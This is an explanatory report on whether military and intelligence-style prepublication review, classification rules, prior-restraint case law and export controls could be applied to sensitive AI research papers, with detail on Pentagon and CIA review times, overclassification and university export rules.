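# Could defense-style prepublication review work for sensitive AI research?

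## What prepublication review is and when governments may impose it

In prepublication review, someone other than the author checks a piece of writing or research before release and can delay, change or stop its publication. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have reviewed their own people's writing this way for decades, and export-control offices have authority over some researchers who never worked for a government. In 2026, US officials began applying similar controls to frontier models, meaning AI models that were among the most capable at the time.

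A laboratory's model might find a mathematical weakness in the encryption that protects bank transfers. Publishing a paper on it would show attackers where to look, but banks need to know about the weakness before they can start changing their software. Someone has to decide whether the paper appears, when, and with how much left out. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the leading AI companies to pause work of roughly this kind after they told the National Security Agency, the US code-making and code-breaking service, how fast the work was progressing.

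### Four sources of control

A reviewer's power over an author can come from a job, from a grant, from a statute or from nothing firmer than a request.

A person's job is the firmest of these grounds. People accept a duty to submit their writing for review when they join certain agencies or receive a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. The Department of Defense applies this duty to all current, former and retired employees, contractors and service members who have had access to its information or facilities or who signed a nondisclosure agreement. The duty lasts for life and covers scientific papers, memoirs and novels about military matters, but not, for example, a gardening book unrelated to the author's service. A physicist who never took such a job has no duty on this ground to submit papers to the Pentagon.

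Governments can also impose this duty through funding. The National Defense University (NDU), a Pentagon institution, counts contractors, grantees and all their subcontractors among its affiliates. Every affiliate signs an agreement that includes review as a lifetime obligation, according to NDU's *What Is Prepublication Review?* Researchers can avoid this obligation by turning down the grant, which is much easier for a rich AI company than for a university group.

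Governments can require a licence by law without anyone's consent. Export controls, the main example, require a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or people. An engineer who emails technical drawings to an overseas facility makes either themselves or their employer an exporter, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". US export rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research meant for open publication, from licensing, but the scope of this exemption has changed over the years. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, faced a licensing rule for arms exports. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that he told a federal court the rule left him unable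 to teach his own algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it.

An informal request is not legally binding. A laboratory may agree to one out of public spirit, or because the same government buys its products and could regulate them. The encryption pause was such a request, though it is unclear whether every company complied. It went further than review, since a laboratory that stops the work has no paper to submit. The White House also chose a voluntary approach in its executive order of June 2, 2026, which outlined a 30-day government preview of very capable AI models, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Such arrangements may be less voluntary in practice. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

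### What the government can classify

To classify government information is to formally mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, which limits access to cleared people. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) ties each level to the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if they have significant doubt about the level, they must use the lower one. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. If they cannot name an earlier date or event for release, classification usually lasts ten years, though they may set a term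 of up to 25.

Controlled unclassified information, a category below these levels, is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires agencies to protect. Pentagon reviewers screen for it too, so they may require cuts to a manuscript that contains no classified information.

Research that a company or university produces on its own normally falls outside these rules. An official may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. The White House order lists cryptology, and scientific matters relating to national security, among the things that officials may classify, but this requirement still applies. If an AI company finds a weakness in a cipher with its own staff and computers, it has not produced that information for the government, so the government cannot classify it. If the company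 had done the same work under a federal contract and believed that the result needed classification, it would have had to protect the result and send it to the responsible agency, which would then have 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it, whether in a government laboratory or at home. Lawyers call this "born secret". Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

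### The rule against prior restraint

If officials wanted to stop a paper that they could not classify, and its author had never signed an agreement, they would need a prior restraint, which is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts almost never grant one.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which arose from a 1925 Minnesota law that let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. In 1927 a county attorney used the law against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that had accused the chief of police of graft and of illicit relations with gangsters, and the trial court banned the paper permanently. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held the law unconstitutional as the state had applied it. Anyone the paper had libeled could still sue, and the state could still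 prosecute, but it could not make a publisher satisfy a judge before printing. The law did let a publisher defend himself by proving that his charges were true and his motives good. Hughes reasoned, however, that if a judge could demand that proof, a legislature could give the same job to an administrative officer, which would be a short step from "a complete system of censorship", by which he meant something close to a review office with authority over the general public.

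He did allow exceptions. He wrote that no one would question the government's power to stop wartime publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

Forty years later the government went to court over the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of decision-making on Vietnam, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing it. The Court repeated that any system of prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" of invalidity, and it found that the government had not met its burden. According to the encyclopedia entry *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the ruling came only seventeen days after the first article. Although the government lost, temporary orders had barred the newspapers from publishing the study for more than a week of that time.

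The Court's joint opinion is very short, and the tests lawyers now argue over come from the separate opinions. Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He rejected claims that it "could" or "might" do harm. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would surely bring "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". He thought the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret but still voted against it. Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he objected that Congress had never authorized such injunctions and noted that the government could still prosecute after publication. Among the statutes he listed is one that makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and ciphers. Applying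 it to a private laboratory's discovery would depend on who may classify that discovery.

White and Stewart supplied two of the six votes in the majority, and each joined the other's opinion. White objected partly because no statute authorized the restraint, and Congress could pass one for AI research. In 1979, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, in a case where the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act.

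Mark and Scher apply these precedents to a proposal to classify AI research. Although they favor the idea, they conclude that it would be a "classic prior restraint" and presumptively unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government would also need new powers from Congress. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing system for releasing AI models than of restrictions on papers about them.

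Most AI papers would surely fail Stewart's test. A cheaper way to train a model could do harm only after other people had spent months and a good deal of money building something with it, and that harm is hard to call "immediate." A working attack on encryption now in use comes much closer to the troopship example, but a court would still want to know how soon anyone could use the attack and whether the information was already public.

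These limits do not bind a company that reviews its own staff's papers, because the First Amendment restrains only Congress and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states. If managers tell a researcher to hold a paper, the researcher can argue or resign, but resigning does not end a duty of confidence. The government has some of the same freedom when it acts as an employer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980) concerned Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who had promised in 1968 to submit his writing for review but published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without doing so. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified, but the Court still awarded it Snepp's profits because he had broken his agreement by skipping the review. Three justices dissented, arguing that no secret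 had come out and no statute authorized the penalty. The majority left Snepp some protection, since the CIA would have had to seek a court injunction if he had submitted the manuscript and then refused the agency's cuts.

In the United States, the strongest legal power to hold back an AI paper usually belongs to the company that employs its authors. Officials who want a paper held therefore have good reason to ask the company instead of going to court. But a request backed by a threat can count as a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the source of the "heavy presumption" language, the Court struck down a Rhode Island commission's practice of sending book distributors notices that listed objectionable titles and hinted at prosecution. A company that agrees willingly has no such grounds to object.

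### Capability research, safety research and papers that are both

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. Examples include new training algorithms that reach the same performance with less computing power, and decentralized training, which spreads the work across many scattered computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names decentralized training as research that governments might want to prohibit under an international halt, because it would make compliance harder for them to check. Safety research measures, explains or reduces the harm that AI systems may do. It includes tests of how often a model's filters let weapons instructions through, and methods for examining a model's internal calculations for signs of deception.

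Safety research and capability research overlap. Zhang and Henderson want the government to evaluate whether models hold or can reconstruct nuclear secrets. Suppose testers get a model to produce a correct weapon design. The finding that the model can do this is safety research, and the public has an obvious interest in it. But the transcript contains a weapon design, which may be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment the model wrote it, and the prompts show others how to obtain one. A reviewer who sorts whole papers into "safety" and "capability" will get this one wrong either way. Classification practice handles the problem better because it calls for officials to move a small classified portion into a separate addendum where practicable and leave the rest of the document open.

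### Four tests of a review system

Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and virologists have all lived under some form of review, with very different results, and four tests make their experience comparable.

Review time runs from submission to decision, and its importance depends on how fast the field moves. A three-month review matters little to a military historian, but in AI, a newer model can make a result obsolete in that time.

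Overclassification means withholding information whose release would do no real harm, or withholding it for longer than the harm lasts. Outsiders can't see what is still withheld, so most of the evidence comes from material released through an appeal, a leak or declassification, which is not a fair sample. The damage goes beyond the lost papers. Justice Stewart wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified," because people stop taking the markings seriously.

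Secrecy rules cannot prevent independent rediscovery, in which another group reaches the same result without access to the first group's work. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply. Many groups can afford that. Other advances can be shown to work only in large experiments, which few groups can run, so they should stay secret for longer. Secrets can also leak, but leaked information stays classified until an official declassifies it, so cleared researchers may be unable to discuss what everyone else has read.

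The last test is how secrecy affected people who needed the finding to defend their systems. Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, which means first telling the people who can fix a weakness, then publishing after an agreed time. Government secrecy can prevent that first step, because most of the engineers who would have to replace a bank's encryption lack security clearance.

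## How the Pentagon and the CIA review manuscripts

The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review is the Pentagon's central reviewer. It checks official and defense-industry work before release, as well as books that people write in their own time, according to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021). (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.) The office reviews both research papers and war memoirs, so its rules are a fair guide to what AI researchers would face under defense-style review.

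### One technical paper at the Pentagon

If a computer scientist at an Air Force laboratory writes a paper on making image-recognition software harder to fool as part of her job, it comes under the Department of Defense's Instruction 5230.29, *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014). Her laboratory can clear an uncontroversial paper itself. It must send the paper to the central office if, for example, the work might attract national interest or start a dispute between agencies, or if it contains technical data that may be "militarily critical" and that nobody has yet ruled on. Militarily critical subjects include computer security, surveillance and reconnaissance, so her paper probably qualifies.

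The laboratory first checks that the paper matches its own policy position and contains nothing classified or controlled. It must also consider whether a reader could combine the paper with public data to work out a secret. A government official then signs DD Form 1910, the clearance request, to confirm that the laboratory approves the release; contractors may not sign it. The central office accepts only the full and final text, submitted at least 15 working days before the author needs an answer. It may return the paper without action if there is too little time to review it.

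These rules fit badly with how scientists publish. Conferences often ask for an abstract long before the paper, and the review office must clear the two separately. Under Department of Defense guidance, showing the work to even one person who lacks the necessary clearance counts as public disclosure, so a researcher would need approval before a journal's referees could read it. If the referees asked for another experiment, she would have to go back to the office, which asks to see any substantive change.

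She would follow different rules if she had written the paper in her spare time or after leaving the laboratory. The Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) covers private work by current and former personnel. They must submit anything that contains official information and relates to national security, and anything their nondisclosure agreements cover. Official information includes whatever "relates to" information the department holds, so it is hard to know what the definition excludes. Authors must submit the work themselves, not through a lawyer or publisher. They should allow 20 business days for a technical paper, 15 for an ordinary article and 120 for a book. The 2014 instruction asked for only 30 working days for a book.

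If a paper touches on another agency's business, the office refers it to that agency and waits while it reviews the paper on its own timetable. The Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA's) *Prepublication Review* estimates up to 20 business days for technical items and about 30 to 90 for long works, but DIA gives official products priority over private ones.

None of these times is binding. Under the 2024 memorandum, if an office expects to take more than 120 business days, a colonel or a civilian of similar rank must explain the delay in writing. Beyond 180 days, a general or senior executive must approve an extension, and beyond 240, the office must justify the delay to the Pentagon's head of administration. Because this schedule applies to every kind of submission, a technical paper can take more than five months, almost six times its 20-day target, without anyone having to explain why, and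 the author may not treat the lack of a reply as permission to publish.

The office can clear the paper outright, clear it with binding amendments, with recommendations, or with both, or refuse to clear it. The recommendations are not binding, but an author who ignores one loses the department's promise not to take action against her if someone later finds classified information in the text. That promise covers only authors who submit in good faith and adopt every change.

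An author has 30 days to ask for reconsideration and 60 to appeal to a senior defense intelligence official. She cannot go to court until that official decides, and the memorandum sets no deadline for the decision. In her challenge, she must show that the government has officially acknowledged, released or declassified the specific information, and a list of newspaper articles is not enough. That may work for a memoirist who can cite a declassified cable, but a scientist with a new result has no earlier release to cite, and the memorandum gives her no way to argue simply that the result is harmless. Under the 2014 instruction, an appeal over an official paper need only state a basis for release.

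The memorandum was temporary and originally due to expire in November 2025. On September 2, 2025, the Department of War extended it to November 8, 2026, according to the department's *Directive-Type Memorandums*. The department may since have renewed or replaced it. Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm, listed no new version of the underlying instructions among the rules it published between mid-January and early May 2026.

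### Security review and policy review

In a security review under the 2014 instruction, reviewers look for classified or controlled information, and for unclassified details that could together expose a secret. They also do a policy review to check that the text does not conflict with the established policies or programs of the department or the government.

An official who classifies a passage must be able to describe the damage its release would do, and may not classify it to spare an agency embarrassment. Neither rule applies when a reviewer cuts a passage on policy grounds. Suppose the computer scientist found that software the Air Force had already bought was easy to fool, and she left the method out of her paper. A security reviewer might have no objection, but a policy reviewer could still object that the paper contradicts the Air Force's public position, as embarrassing findings usually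 do.

The department has partly acknowledged the problem. Instruction 5230.09, the Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019), exempts the Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, from policy review because the office is independent. Students and teachers at military colleges get a smaller concession, which lets them disagree with official policy in print if they describe it accurately and reviewers find that "DoD interests are not jeopardized", a phrase the instruction does not define.

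The 2024 memorandum is an improvement for private work. Under it, the department can require authors to cut classified information, information protected by law or regulation (including export-controlled data), and anything covered by their own nondisclosure agreements. Reviewers can remove other unclassified material only if the department can show an "identifiable and describable risk to national security". They can't require cuts just because a work conflicts with policy. But the department's public guidance still describes a single "security and policy review". The Pentagon has also tightened control of unclassified information in general. The Washington Times (2025) reported that new press rules required military and civilian officials to get approval before releasing any information.

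The CIA applies its own version of policy review to current staff and contractors. It can block even unclassified work that could impair the author's job performance, interfere with the agency's functions or harm US foreign relations. Rebecca H. (2016), in *The "Right to Write" in the Information Age*, an article in the CIA's own journal, notes that this test of "appropriateness" often requires subjective judgment and ends in negotiation. Employees can avoid this test by resigning, which she calls "admittedly drastic". Former employees are supposed to face only the classification test, but its strictness has varied with the director. She reports that the CIA's review board approved very little under Porter Goss and far more under George Tenet, Michael Hayden and Leon Panetta.

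### Why the courts allow it

The CIA has required secrecy agreements since its founding in 1947. It defended them in court in 1972, after it discovered that a former officer, Victor Marchetti, was writing about sensitive subjects. In *United States v. Marchetti*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced his agreement. The court let the agency cut only classified information that the government had not officially released, and expected it to respond within 30 days. Marchetti's manuscript ran to 578 pages, according to Rebecca H., and reviewers demanded more than 300 cuts. He contested many of them, and 168 remained at the end of the legal negotiations.

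Eight years later, the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp. Under that ruling, an author who skipped review could lose the profits from a book even if the government conceded that it contained nothing classified.

Officials then extended the system to many more people. In *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (2019), Edgar, Immerman, Goodman and colleagues recount that President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies in 1983 to add a review clause to the agreements signed by everyone with access to the most restricted intelligence. Congress's auditors estimated that the order would affect about 128,000 people outside the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Members of both parties objected, and Reagan suspended it in March 1984. But agencies kept using a 1981 form that imposed nearly the same duty, and by 1988 about 450,000 people had signed such agreements. According to the plaintiffs, the Pentagon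 now imposes lifelong review on all 2.9 million of its people, including many who have never seen a classified document. Anyone who proposes a narrow review system for a few AI laboratories should expect similar pressure to expand it.

Five former officials sued over this system, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In their complaint, *Edgar et al v. Coats et al*, they argued that the rules were too vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland dismissed the case in *Edgar v. Coats*, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Edgar v. Haines* on June 23, 2021. The appeals court found the review systems "reasonable" measures to protect sensitive information and clear enough to tell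 authors what to submit, according to Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The refusal set no precedent but left the former officials with no further appeal.

Congress also tried to improve the system. In 2017 the two intelligence committees told the Director of National Intelligence to write, within 180 days, a common policy that provided for timely decisions and a prompt appeal. No policy had appeared when the lawsuit began 23 months later. The intelligence agencies' directive on prepublication review is dated July 2024.

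Prepublication review binds only people who have signed an agreement to submit to it. Courts have let the CIA use these agreements to hold up books by its former employees, but not to stop other people from publishing. Most AI researchers have signed nothing with an intelligence agency. The simplest way for officials to gain the same power over them would be to offer clearances or contracts that include a review clause.

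### The CIA's board and its backlog

The CIA's reviewers, now called the Prepublication Classification Review Board, claim authority over a wide range of material. Under the rules in the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, current and former staff must submit anything "intelligence related" that they plan to make public, including novels, résumés and tattoos. Scientific developments count if the author discusses them in an intelligence context.

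Authors also need approval before showing a draft to a co-author, editor or family member. A mathematician would need approval before asking an outside colleague to check a proof. Fondacaro (2026), in *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript*, reported that the CIA had told Zachary Young, a Navy veteran, and his publisher to delete a book about his defamation case against CNN. In its letter, the agency reminded Young that he needed approval before sharing the draft. The article appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, and gives Young's side of the dispute.

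The board's workload has grown enormously. The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, according to a draft report by its inspector general that Edgar and his co-plaintiffs quote. (Rebecca H. gives 42 for 1977.) The figures are not quite comparable because only about 3,400 of the 2015 submissions were manuscripts. The number of pages, probably a better guide, rose from about 1,000 a year in the mid-1970s to 150,000 in 2014. These are the agency's own figures and are public only because the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for records. The lawsuit produced thousands of pages from several agencies, according to the Knight Institute.

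The CIA's Publications Review Board had no full-time members until 2007, according to an interview in Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*. Its chairman told Congress in 1983 that the average review took 13 days and that the board nearly always met its 30-day limit. About three decades later, the inspector general projected in a draft report that reviewing a book would take more than a year, and attributed this to the complexity of the manuscripts and a large backlog. The agency now promises only that reviews will take "from days to months" and warns that even a résumé may take months.

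Several individual cases have known times.

| Book | Who reviewed it | Time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar, *Beyond Snowden* | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, CIA, NSA | 3 months | Author accepted cuts he disagreed with | U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland |
| Richard Immerman, *The Hidden Hand* | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, CIA | 10 months, with appeals | Reviewers gave back about 80% of what they had cut | U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland |
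| Melvin Goodman, *Whistleblower at the CIA* | CIA | 11 months | Author removed passages, including some on drones | U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland |
| George Tenet, *At the Center of the Storm* | A special CIA committee | About a year | Published | Rebecca H. |
| James Lacatski, Colm Kelleher and George Knapp, *Skinwalkers at the Pentagon* | Pentagon review office and at least three agencies | About 14 months | Cleared with amendments | The Black Vault |

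These five books are a poor sample. Three were written by people who sued the government, and the facts in their rows are allegations that the court accepted only to decide whether to dismiss the case. Goodman said most of his other books took less than two months to review. None of the five is a technical paper, and the public record on technical papers consists mainly of target review times.

*Skinwalkers at the Pentagon*, a book about a government program on unidentified flying objects, is the best documented of them because The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records, obtained the correspondence. The authors submitted the manuscript in March 2020, and the Pentagon's review office gave its decision on May 11, 2021. The office had sent the manuscript to the DIA, the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security, which all cleared it, although the DIA asked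 for amendments. Most of the changes protected people's names, personal details and health information, and Kelleher said afterwards that reviewers had also removed references to particular offices. The reviewer in charge blamed the delay on the pandemic, slow replies and the need to coordinate several agencies. "We never intend for reviews to take this long," she wrote. Lacatski, who had run the program, suspected that a single person was holding up the book. He asked her to give the slow office a firm deadline and to treat silence after that as consent, which would have reversed the usual rule.

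The pandemic can't explain all of the delays, because referral to other agencies caused similar ones in earlier years. Immerman, a historian, waited nearly three months to learn that the CIA was reading part of his manuscript, and several more weeks to learn that it was reading all of it. He could get no information from the agency. Michael Richter, a former intelligence official, waited more than seven months in 2014 for the Pentagon to decide an appeal about one sentence. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on secrecy, blamed the same practice of referring documents between agencies for a backlog of about 400 million old pages at the National Archives.

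An AI laboratory could accept the Pentagon's 20-business-day target for technical papers, but a fourteen-month review would probably last longer than public interest in the model the paper discussed. Most of the extra time comes from referring manuscripts to other agencies, and an AI paper could easily concern the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Commerce Department at once.

### How much do reviewers withhold without need?

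The government counts its classification decisions, but the counts are little help in judging how many were wrong. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report for Fiscal Year 2014* (2015) gives the office's goal as keeping classification "to the minimum necessary". In that fiscal year, officials made 46,800 original decisions to declare something secret, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2015). They also made 77.5 million derivative decisions, more than 1,600 for each original one, in which someone carries an existing secret into a new document.

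Edgar and his co-plaintiffs cite the rise from 16 million classification decisions in 1980 to 49.5 million in 2017 as evidence that the system is expanding. But the 2017 total was more than a third lower than the 2014 total, perhaps because officials became more careful or agencies changed how they count. The totals don't show whether any particular decision was wrong.

Declassification figures don't reliably show how often officials classify material unnecessarily. In 2014, agencies reviewed 64.6 million pages of older records and released 27.8 million, or 43%. Many of the released pages may have held real secrets when officials first classified them, and reviewers may have been too cautious in keeping the other 57% closed.

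Agencies also seem to find it hard to classify less. A 1976 CIA study, which Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013) quotes, found that the executive branch had cut the number of people with authority to classify from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971. It found little sign that the amount of classified paper had fallen to match.

Disputes over particular manuscripts are better evidence, because a second official looks at the same words. Immerman had cited public sources for every factual statement in his book, and reviewers cut some passages that repeated what the CIA itself had published. After an appeal and a meeting, the agencies restored about four-fifths of the material they had redacted. Marchetti recovered close to half of his redacted material. But people with weak cases seldom appeal, so these rates probably overstate the errors in an average review. Officials may also give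 way on a passage because they are tired of arguing.

Reviewers have also disagreed with one another. Anthony Shaffer, a former Army reserve officer, submitted a memoir that the Army cleared with modest changes. Months later the DIA saw a copy, consulted the NSA and other agencies, and decided that about 250 passages had to be removed, including one explaining that "sig int" is short for signals intelligence. Some of the disagreement may have come from carelessness by the Army. Thomas Reed Willemain, who wrote a broadly friendly memoir of his time at the NSA, found that the agency had cut a fact it had already declassified in a court filing.

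Some of the CIA review board's inconsistency comes from bad record-keeping. Three former CIA officers told Rebecca H. that the board had cut passages from their new work that it had already cleared in earlier books. The board had no complete, searchable archive of what it had approved, a problem the CIA's inspector general reported in 2009. Board members had complained as early as 1981 that they could not keep track of what was already public.

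Other cuts may be deliberate attempts to suppress embarrassing or critical material. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, argues in Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) that reviewers often hold up material that is merely embarrassing. Goodman believed that every change the CIA demanded in his 2017 book was meant to avoid embarrassment. In 2012, after complaints that reviewers favored loyalists, the CIA opened an internal inquiry into whether they were suppressing criticism. It had not released the findings by 2019. Outsiders cannot determine why the cuts were made without seeing the deleted passages.

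A count of deletions also excludes what authors decide not to write. Edgar, a cybersecurity specialist, accepted deletions he thought were wrong to stay on good terms with his reviewers, and he dropped some articles altogether. Goodman left public information about the CIA's director out of a later manuscript to avoid a quarrel. A safety researcher who depended on the same office for every future paper would have the same reason to keep quiet.

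### What review prevents

A lot of material does pass review. Goodman has published nine books, several of them critical of the agency that reviewed them. Kelleher expected reviewers to cut some of an appendix summarizing more than 100 reports to the DIA, but they left all of it in. Defenders of the system say agencies clear most submissions. That may well be true, but the public guidance of the Pentagon and the CIA gives no clearance rate.

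Review also benefits authors. The CIA describes it as a "safe harbor" from legal liability, and the Pentagon offers similar protection by promising not to pursue authors who accept its changes. That protection would matter a good deal to an AI researcher who wanted to publish a test of a model's weapons knowledge but feared prosecution for a detail she hadn't realized was sensitive. Reviewers also often suggest other wording that keeps the author's point.

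Review presumably catches real secrets too, but the public can't see the ones it catches. Marchetti's 168 remaining deletions are about the closest thing to evidence, since they were upheld after he challenged them. Defenders of review can also point to authors who published without permission, such as Philip Agee, a former CIA officer whose books in the 1970s led Congress to make it a crime to reveal the identities of undercover personnel. Snepp, the most famous author to skip review, is a much weaker example because of what the government conceded in his case.

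Agee's case also shows that review can do little against someone who means to disclose secrets. Rebecca H. concedes that stopping such a person is "practically impossible." Critics conclude that the real purpose of review is to prevent accidents, and the Knight Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* argues that the threat of punishment does this more directly. It says that people who never held the highest clearances, and those who left government more than ten years ago, are unlikely to know anything that would cause serious harm if released by accident. The argument seems strong for retired officials whose memories are fading, but it is weaker for working scientists, who may not realize that a harmless-looking result gives someone else the missing piece of a weapon. They would learn this only from a reviewer with access to the secret part of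 the work.

Many secrets get out by other routes. Rebecca H. reports that agencies referred 153 leaks of classified information to the Department of Justice between 2005 and 2009. The FBI investigated 24 of them, and prosecutors indicted nobody.

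## Export controls and university research

Two sets of export rules may require university scientists to get a government licence before sharing what they know, even if they have never held a security clearance or signed a secrecy agreement. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the information needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover a much wider range of civilian goods and knowledge with possible military uses, such as advanced computer chips.

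### How a conversation can be an export

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) define "technical data" to include the information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a weapon or other item on the US Munitions List. The definition excludes general science commonly taught at universities and information already in the public domain. A researcher can export technical data by explaining a paper to a foreign colleague in the next office. The regulations also control "defense services", which include helping a foreigner design a listed item, so a private lecture can break the rules even if nobody hands over a document.

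The Commerce Department defines a release of knowledge just as broadly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign person can receive controlled technology by inspecting equipment, reading a draft or talking to someone. US citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons. Many of these exchanges need no licence, depending on the technology, the recipient's country and how the recipient will use it.

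Suppose an AI company in San Francisco asks an engineer to test whether an unreleased model will help someone make a chemical weapon. She is a Canadian citizen who was born an Iranian citizen, and she has no green card. If the model answers with controlled production details and she reads them, the company has made a deemed export. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the export is to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship. If the details count as technical data about a weapon, it is also an export to Iran under the State Department's rules, which count every citizenship a person has ever held.

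Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) warns that AI companies cannot always tell in advance which set of rules an answer will fall under. If the engineer were a Chinese citizen, the applicable rules would determine whether she could do the work at all. Commerce would consider an individual application that included her résumé, but the company would have to keep her away from controlled work while it waited. The State Department's policy is to deny such licences for Chinese nationals. The article recommends writing a "technology control plan", which sets out who may see what, and logging what internal models produce. It expects companies would still have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information.

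These rules therefore especially burden safety research that tests models for weapons knowledge. Researchers doing this work look for controlled information, which an engineer making a model run faster may never see.

### The San Diego papers and the 1985 directive

By 1980, officials were applying export rules to scientific meetings. That year, the Commerce Department told the organizers of a Santa Barbara conference on computer memory that they might need a licence to let Soviet-bloc scientists attend. The organizers withdrew those scientists' invitations.

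A much larger dispute followed in August 1982, when an international optics society, now called SPIE, met in San Diego. Shortly before the meeting, the Pentagon objected that many of the papers described work it had funded but had not gone through its clearance process. Officials also warned that presenting the papers to an audience that included Soviet scientists might violate export law. Authors withdrew more than 100 papers, none of them classified. The Pentagon did not need a court order, because few authors would risk prosecution or their next grant over one conference talk.

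The National Academies, which advise the government on science, already had a panel studying the problem under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared that September. After classified briefings from intelligence agencies, the panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but concluded that very little of it came through universities and open scientific exchange, and far more through espionage and ordinary trade. The panel argued that the United States would do better to stay ahead through "security by accomplishment" than to try to hide its science.

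The panel still allowed for a small gray area between open and classified research. A technology fell into it only if it was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and use, had identifiable military applications, and offered the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit. The United States also had to be the only source, unless the other countries that had the technology guarded it equally well. That last condition would rule out many AI results today, because laboratories in several countries are working on the same problems.

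For research in the gray area, the panel proposed that authors send a manuscript to the funding agency and the journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to review it and ask for changes, but could not insist on them. The panel also accepted that the government might keep citizens of certain countries from working directly on such projects.

President Ronald Reagan settled the policy on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, which left out the gray area. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, reproduces the central provisions. Under the directive, if national security requires control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the means of control "is classification". Agencies may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report that research, "except as provided in applicable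 U.S. Statutes". Agencies also had to decide whether a project needed classification before funding it, so that scientists would know the terms before they started work.

The directive's exception for statutes left the export laws in place. The directive protects only government-funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not cover work that an AI company funds itself.

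### Does the directive still stand?

The directive appears to be still in force in 2026, though agencies have sometimes ignored it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they began adding publication limits and bans on foreign staff to contracts for unclassified work. In a 2004 survey by two university associations, 20 institutions reported 138 such clauses. The Pentagon eventually told its own agencies to stop. Its head of acquisition wrote in a June 2008 memorandum that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (Aftergood 2008). The Pentagon issued similar guidance in May 2010, which suggests that the first memorandum had not been enough.

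The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), a guide for officials who screen grant proposals, still takes its definition of fundamental research from the 1985 directive. This shows that the department still uses the definition, but an official declining to restrict a paper because of the directive would be stronger evidence that it still has force. A president could also withdraw the directive at any time without asking Congress.

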